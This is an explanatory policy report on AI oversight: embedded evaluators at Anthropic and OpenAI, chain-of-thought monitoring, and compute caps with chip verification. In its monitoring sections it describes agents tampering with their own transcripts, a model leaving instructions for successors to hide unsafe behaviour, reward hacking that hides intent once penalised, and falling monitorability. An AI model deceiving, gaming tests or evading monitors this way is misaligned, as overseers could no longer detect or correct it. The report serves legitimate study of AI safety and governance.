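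For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining test scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

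The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

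Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But even if the estimates were right, the company could improve its models only twice as fast if something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, slowed it down. An authority that received only the employees' estimates would then greatly overestimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

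### Evaluators inside the companies

METR could make its estimate only because Anthropic let it see unpublished data. An embedded evaluator works inside the company alongside its staff and has such access continuously. Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage the training of its successor inside the company, long before any customer used it. Someone who has only the model also cannot find out whether the company's alarms cover all its uses, or how staff respond when one goes off.

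In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman matched the promise for OpenAI, offering "employee-like access".

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's study of the company's pace as separate from this programme (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

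OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Their tasks are narrower than the word "employee" suggests:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring.
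- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers will see relevant code, training data and the reasoning that models wrote during reinforcement learning, and may question unfinished versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

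Access to people is more limited. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees could tell evaluators about problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement, but they are unlikely to raise a serious complaint if OpenAI has to be told first.

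OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak with more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. His judgement seems right, because Apollo's and Transluce's assignments have end dates and agreed subjects, while employees hear about upcoming projects informally.

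OpenAI gave employees another reason to be careful in October, when it dismissed three people who worked on safety for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would weaken the evaluators' work whatever the reason for the dismissals.

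### Who controls the findings and who pays

The companies and evaluators argued over publication for much of the autumn. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, three weeks after Amodei's promise. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions. It says it lets evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

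When METR studied Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that a detailed account of what drives the acceleration could help other companies go faster. The worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. A government agency that received the full version could check METR's work without revealing the details to other companies.

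Caution by evaluators is harder to see than redaction, which at least leaves a visible gap. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that they praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they also said they had weighed the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

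Payment creates a similar pressure. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, while the nonprofits in its planned pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, have signed an open letter in which evaluators ask for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The letter also opposes evaluators doing other significant business with the companies they assess. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Donations can keep an evaluator independent, but they may not cover permanent teams in every frontier company.

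### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

GovAI names two older regulators as examples to follow. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners inside the largest of them.

| | Visiting auditor | Embedded evaluator at an AI company | Nuclear inspector or bank examiner |
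|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Records for a fixed period | Systems and staff that the company has agreed to open | Whatever the agency may lawfully demand |
| Who pays | The company | The company or the evaluator's donors | The agency, from compulsory fees |
| Whom they tell | The company, and sometimes the public | The company, and the public after redactions | The agency |
| What they can stop | Nothing | Nothing | The agency can order a halt |

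Nuclear operators and banks also pay for their own supervision, but they pay a fee to the agency and cannot choose the inspector. An AI company can choose an evaluator it expects to get along with and decline to renew the contract after a critical report. Charging all frontier companies a compulsory fee and having a public body assign the evaluators would remove most of this problem without spending taxpayers' money.

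On-site inspectors can miss problems. In 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after someone who had seen operators sleeping in the control room reported it. The agency had inspectors at the plant, but it depended on that report. This is a good argument for letting evaluators embedded in AI companies talk to any employee.

Bank supervision is a less encouraging example. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost roughly $6 billion on trades made in London in 2012. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the OCC had not followed up on reports that traders were repeatedly breaking the bank's own risk limits. The examiners had access, legal authority and some of the relevant numbers, but did not act in time.

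### Reading a model's reasoning

Companies use software to monitor what models do, such as which files they open and which addresses they contact. Thousands of copies of a model may be working at once, too many for people to watch directly. Companies also test models, but researchers told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that results often cannot predict how a model will behave in the real world. Monitoring during actual use does not depend on such predictions.

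Monitoring software can also read a model's written chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper led by Korbak and Balesni, proposed using this as a safety tool. Bengio and Pachocki co-wrote it with them and others, and Hinton and Sutskever endorsed it.

A second AI model reads the first model's reasoning as it appears and looks for signs of bad intent, such as a plan to fake a test result. If it finds any, it can block the next action or alert a person. A monitor that checks only actions might not detect an attack until it begins, but the plan may appear in the reasoning several steps earlier.

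A model's written reasoning can reveal much that its final answers don't. For example, UA.News reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a model might write down what it is really doing. First, a hard problem may take more steps than the model can work through internally, so it has to use the text as a scratchpad. Second, the model may tend to explain itself because it learned from human writing in which people do so. The first reason gives more protection, because a model that needs the scratchpad cannot easily leave out an essential step, while a tendency to explain itself can disappear with further training.

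In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote openly in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat, and a weaker model caught it by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, the model cheated somewhat less at first, but with enough training it went on cheating and stopped mentioning it. Penalising bad thoughts can therefore remove the evidence a developer needs to detect bad behaviour. Baker and colleagues recommended leaving the chain of thought alone during training, even though that means accepting some bad behaviour that a developer could have trained away.

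Models may leave information out of their written reasoning even when training hasn't penalized them for disclosing it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The questions were easy enough for the models to use the hint without writing about it. A complicated cyberattack would be harder to plan without written reasoning, so these results probably overstate how often a monitor would miss one.

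That protection shrinks as models improve, because tasks that once required a scratchpad become easy enough to do without one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's written reasoning revealed less about its behaviour to people and monitoring software. This finding fits Pachocki's warning about chain-of-thought monitoring. GovAI cites OpenAI's documentation for Astra as evidence that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

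A company might not notice this decline from its alarms. Suppose its agents carry out a million tasks a day, and 100 of these involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks would produce about 90 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. Spending five minutes checking each alarm would take about 105 people working eight-hour days.

If a new model writes down its intentions in only 30% of the bad cases, the monitor catches 27 instead of 90, but the total number of alarms falls by less than 1%. The company couldn't tell from the totals that it was now missing most of the misbehaviour. It would have to measure monitorability separately, for example by getting a model to misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitor catches it. One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is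 whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable in OpenAI's models.

Developers also have to protect the records from the model. GovAI notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A developer can reduce this risk by immediately copying each line to a machine that the agents cannot reach. But secure storage cannot preserve reasoning that the model does not write down.

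Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, a company might keep using an older model whose reasoning is easier to follow. OpenAI disclosed the decline and released Astra anyway, perhaps because it judged that other safeguards made up for it.

### Who can act on a warning

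Monitoring can stop a model only if someone is willing and able to act on its warnings. OpenAI halted its most capable models in September after discovering what its agents had done. It could do so quickly because the people who received the warning worked for the company that controlled the computers. Internal monitoring can therefore lead to a fast shutdown, as long as managers want one.

Outside evaluators have to persuade a company's managers to act. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading of the evidence,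 that Anthropic had also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR could publish its disagreement but could not require Anthropic to act on it. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

The warning also came late. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it applied to. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had by then finished training at least two newer internal models. Even if METR had been able to stop work on the July models, the company would already have had better ones.

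Publicity can still have consequences. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Unlike METR, a court can compel a company to act. But lawsuits usually come after the harm and may take years, so they are a poor way to stop a three-month training run.

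A faster approach would be to agree beforehand on how to respond when monitors find a problem. IFP suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Under its proposal, a company that passed one would get incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or useful applications. A stricter rule could require the company to pause that research until an evaluator was satisfied.

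METR's figures show why such a rule would need a precise method. If the threshold were a doubling in the rate of progress, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall just below it, but the confidence interval extends well below and well above 2. The company would cite the analysis that gave 1.4, and its critics would cite the one that gave 2.9. A regulator could avoid some of this dispute by choosing the tests and the calculation in advance and by requiring the company to slow down when the result is too uncertain to rule out a breach. The slowdown requirement would sometimes delay harmless work, but it would also give companies a reason to supply better data.

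Giving evaluators the power to stop a company themselves might not help them. While access is voluntary, a company would hesitate to admit evaluators who could halt a training run worth billions of dollars, and might not invite them back if they halted one. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because they report to an agency that can order a shutdown, and the plant's owner cannot exclude the inspectors or the agency.

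## Limiting and verifying computing power

An agency that orders a company to stop a training run must also make sure the company does not continue it on other machines, which requires knowing where the company's chips are and what they are computing. Bengio told CBS News that the need to stop is most acute in training, but he did not specify a method. One possible method is a compute cap, which forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of operations.

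### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

Chips are much harder to hide or duplicate than training methods, which can be sent by email, or stolen model weights, which can be copied at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-authored, makes the best-known case for using this difference to govern AI. Large training runs need big sites that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, and inspectors can count chips and the operations they perform.

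AI chips come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record every new AI chip, and governments could halt production if they had to.

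Governments track enriched uranium for similar reasons, but few people have an everyday use for it. The chips used to train a dangerous model can also run a customer service chatbot or a weather simulation. An authority therefore has to check how owners use their chips as well as how many they have.

### What a cap does, and how it weakens

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a large run achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. The time a run takes is then:

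time = total operations / (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

A company with 100,000 chips would reach the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. One with 1,000 chips would need about eight years, and its model would be obsolete long before it was finished. The authority could therefore limit its oversight to sites with tens of thousands of chips.

This changes as training methods improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, according to the historical estimate cited by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If that continues, the capability of a 10^26 run becomes cheaper as follows:

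| Years after the law | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 11 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1 day | 3.5 months |

After two years, anyone could legally train a model as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10^26 operations when the law passed. The authority could lower the cap threefold each year to compensate, but it would then have to monitor much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips is well below that size, yet in the second year it would need 11 months to train the model that the cap was supposed to prevent.

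Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer architecture, which underlies today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Automated AI research could make such jumps more frequent.

Compute thresholds already exist in law, but they trigger duties instead of forbidding training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the authorities have no independent technical means of confirming the figures developers report. A developer close to a cap would have a strong reason to underreport its compute.

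### Finding the chips

An authority would have to find the chips that already exist and record new ones as they leave the factory. Finding the existing ones is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A secret project would need only about 3% of that remainder to complete a 10^26 run in a month. Epoch identified the buildings for just 15% of all chips, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

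The owner of a registered chip can still move it. A location check estimates where the chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the server's request must come from within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, the smuggler could leave a device in Singapore that answers for the chip. To prevent this, the chip signs its replies with a secret cryptographic key, a procedure called attestation.

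Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does some of this. It estimates a chip's position from network delays and data about the hardware, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains. Customers install it themselves, and in early November 2026 it was still voluntary except for Southeast Asian firms that wanted to become official Nvidia partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software of all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The company says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which would be about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide count.

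Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. Only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips support attestation, and a well-resourced adversary might still fake a location. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip, since a customer in Beijing can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. The U.S. Commerce Department issued separate rules on such remote access in November.

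A buyer who refuses to install the software may lose access to Nvidia's chips, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which may soon become law, would similarly direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to approve including the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to pass the bill, and the president still had to sign it.

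In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more plausible, at least for basic location checks.

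The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March was fairly lenient. It did not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require the security mechanisms. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, notes that the text allows "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. She points out that owners who know when an inspector is coming can move incriminating chips beforehand. The Commerce Department could address this by conducting unannounced audits.

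Even a strict version of the act would do little to enforce a training cap. It covers exports, but OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their training in the United States. It is also meant to detect smuggling, so a company whose chips are all in the right place could still exceed the cap. The act would help enforce a cap mainly by making manufacturers develop tracking that a wider registry could later use.

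Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report chip smugglers 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. The Senate passed it in May 2026 (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill's sponsor cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. On a $100 million fine, an employee could earn $10 million to $30 million, which might persuade someone to report a hidden site that satellites would not detect.

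### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to work out whether it is being used for training or other work. The two usually look different from outside. In training, thousands of chips work at a high, steady load for weeks and repeatedly exchange results with one another. When a data centre runs a model for customers, the load rises and falls with demand, and groups of chips can work independently.

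Software can use such differences to classify what a data centre is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Cloud companies already collect much of this data for billing. But the owners in those tests were not trying to disguise their training, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against people who do. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation.

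Researchers began to work on disguised training in 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that feeds an Nvidia H200, and a related dataset includes training hidden inside work the operator declared as serving a model. An inspector could measure this current without reading the customer's data. A test on one chip is still far from showing that the method would work in a data center with 100,000 chips, where the owner controls the building and the electricity supply.

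Network traffic is another kind of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the data afterwards. The owner can keep the data secret but cannot later misreport what went in or out without detection. The method provides raw evidence for later checks, but it does not address clusters that the owner never declared.

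### Records that an inspector can replay

A company could also prove what it trained by keeping records. Yonadav Shavit worked out a scheme for this in 2023, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
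3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show where each one belongs in the record.
4. The inspectors repeat that short stretch of training and check that it produces weights with the same fingerprint.

Inspectors can check a random sample of fingerprints instead of repeating the whole run. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden model. Each sampled fingerprint has a 1% chance of coming from the secret run. After 300 fingerprints, the chance of having missed the secret run is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company could make detection less likely by using fewer chips, but its secret run would then take longer.

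The scheme has practical difficulties. Two chips may perform the same calculation in a slightly different order and get slightly different results, so inspectors have to allow for small deviations without letting a cheater exploit them. They also have to repeat the calculation with the developer's data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. IFP describes spot checks that would rerun a few workloads automatically without showing them to the other side. It also describes an AI inspector that would examine the secret material, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then wipe its own memory. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting model, but developers currently cannot guarantee how their own models will behave.

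### Controls inside the chip

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could report or restrict their own use through functions called hardware-enabled mechanisms. The simplest is a meter that counts operations. H100 chips already have counters that can do this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could tamper with them.

A stronger design combines the meter with a licence. Petrie's design, as described by Ansari, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which lets the chip work only while an unused allowance remains. An authority issues the allowance as a digitally signed message, so the chip does not need an internet connection. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, the security circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

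In the worked example, each of the 100,000 chips performs 10^21 operations during the 10^26 run. An allowance of that size would run out after 29 days, and a developer that refused to cooperate would not get another. Few other safeguards would physically stop a company without anyone entering its building. But a simple meter counts operations the same way whether the chips are serving customers or training a model, so an authority that renewed the allowance for ordinary business could not tell whether the company then used it to train a forbidden model.

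Petrie and colleagues' later design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is meant to solve this. A second processor sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. It could apply different rules to different kinds of work, and the parties to an agreement could change those rules later. Routing everything through this processor might slow the chip down, but nobody has published figures on how much.

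Neither design exists as a working product. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing further research and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it. The mechanisms would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of at least five and a half years. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability kept falling at the historical rate, it would drop by a factor of more than 400 in that time. A thousand old chips without controls could then do in a week what takes them eight years now. Hardware controls would therefore arrive too late unless something else had slowed research by then.

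Ansari also argues that governance hardware should make tampering visible, as seals do in nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. A government could still open a chip's case and defeat the meter, but inspectors would know. This standard is more realistic than requiring tamper-proof hardware, as long as inspectors can visit often enough to act on what they find.

### Russell's proof-checking chips

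Stuart Russell has proposed building chips that would run software only after verifying a mathematical proof that it is safe. Computers today generally run whatever their owner tells them to, except programs that security software recognises as harmful.

The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program has a certain property, for example that it never writes to another program's memory. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mostly mechanical, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A small circuit on the chip could check the proof.

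Unlike Petrie's licence, a proof would not require an official to approve each use. A developer that disagreed with the authority could still run a system it had proved safe, and no official could sell or withhold permission as a favour. But somebody would have to define "safe" mathematically. That is feasible for a rule about memory, but nobody can yet do it for a rule such as "never deceives its users", or prove that a large neural network obeys such a rule.

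A chip that ran only software proven safe would also reject most existing programs. Russell's rule could apply only to AI accelerators, but owners might then disguise a forbidden model as ordinary scientific software. The proposal is still only a design, and it depends more on safety proofs than on progress in chipmaking.

| Method | State of development in late 2026 | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
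| Location checks | Product: Fleet Intelligence on more than 100,000 chips | Show who is using a chip, or for what |
| Registry of all AI chips | Design; private counts cover many owners | Include chips that nobody has found |
| Classifying work by power and traffic | Working in cooperative data centres; early tests on hidden training | Reliably catch a determined cheater, as far as anyone knows |
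| Replaying records of training | Design | Detect training on undeclared chips |
| On-chip meters and FlexHEG | Design; basic counters exist in current chips | Control chips that manufacturers have already sold |
| Proof-checking chips | Design | Work without safety proofs for neural networks |

Progress on verification is slow partly because so few people work on it. IFP estimates that barely 50 people do worldwide, even by some optimistic measures. It wants the U.S. government and industry to set up shared test clusters, which might cost tens of millions of dollars, and then build a complete data centre that outsiders can verify. It also suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their chips and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. The contest seems the most useful of its proposals, because testing a method only on honest owners gives governments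 little evidence that it would catch a rival who cheats.

### A draft agreement

The most detailed plan for using these methods comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They published it in 2025 with the full text of a possible treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council, and try to bring in nearly every other country.

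Under the agreement, anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek's R1. Developers could keep using R1 and other existing models but could not train a new one on that scale.

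Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to stay in monitored facilities. Under the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so unmonitored owners could do little harm at first. But they could pass the lower limit in 18 days. The coalition would have no reliable way to notice, so it would have to trust them to follow part of the approval rule.

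Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant chip functions to replace some of these inspections and allow more uses. Intelligence agencies, supply records, electricity data and whistleblowers would help find undeclared sites.

The most unusual part of the plan restricts research. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute threefold every year, after three years the same 16 chips could match a present-day 10^24 FLOP training run in 67 days instead of five years. Eventually people could do such training on home computers, which Scher and colleagues think nobody should monitor. They would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands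 of people have the skills for such research. The coalition would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Restricting research is much harder to justify than inspecting data centres, because it stops people from pursuing ideas. It would also be hard to enforce, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, and a government that wanted to cheat could hire a small team in secret. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a cap on computing power would soon stop working without it. The arithmetic supports them unless algorithmic progress slows for some other reason.

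If a country refused to comply, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which seems to leave room for sabotage or force. It would have to act quickly, because the agreement lets countries keep their chips. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could pass the upper limit in seven hours and complete a 10^26 run in 29 days. Destroying the chips and the factories would extend this period to a decade or more, but people would also lose the AI services that run on those chips.

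Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist. Their appendices describe a gradual version that begins with openness and confidence-building. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight such proposals, also think monitoring declared sites is feasible. They conclude that detection of hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail as the necessary compute shrinks, and that existing plans give such detection too little attention.

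IFP would like a narrower agreement. It argues that a reliable deal today would require large-scale inspections or shutdowns, because governments cannot yet check anything more specific. With better verification, they could forbid only the most dangerous automated research. Scher and colleagues would still want the broader ban, because they do not think anyone can predict which model will first become dangerous.

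### Old chips, scattered chips and longer thinking

Millions of chips without any built-in controls are already in use. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that these chips will matter less as faster ones replace them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. If 100,000 old chips are enough for a forbidden run, they remain enough after the world has built ten million new ones. Sensors outside the chips could cover some of this gap, though Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether they can cover every case. An authority could also require owners to switch off chips that it cannot check.

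Developers might also spread a run across many sites. Large runs usually need very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before they exchange results. Under the draft agreement, a site with 16 chips would be small enough to escape monitoring. A thousand such sites could together reach the 10^24 limit in less than two days if the connections were perfect, or in 18 days if slow connections wasted 90% of their capacity.

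Such a plan would require somebody to buy 16,000 chips, at a cost of about $500 million in 2025 prices, and run a thousand sites without anyone talking. Rewards for whistleblowers and a registry of chip sales would be more useful against it than satellites. Renting the chips from several cloud companies would be easier to hide, since each company would see only part of the run. To detect it, the companies would have to check their customers' identities and report large users to a common authority, which could add up the totals.

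A harder problem is that a training cap does not count the computation a finished model uses to reason, and developers now improve results by letting models reason for longer. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If it reasons for 100 million tokens about one problem, it uses 2 × 10^19 operations, one five-hundredth of the draft agreement's lower limit. One chip could do that in about 14 hours. A developer could also use such reasoning to write training material for a smaller model and leave those operations out of its reported total.

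Scher and colleagues concede that their plan depends on training remaining the main source of new capabilities. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, they say, governments would also need more intrusive measures to control its use. This is their main argument for acting early. Lifland's group prefers to limit all the compute that a company devotes to AI research, including long reasoning by automated researchers. An authority enforcing that limit would have to distinguish a model that helps a customer write software from one that helps its developer build a successor, and the two can look almost identical from outside.

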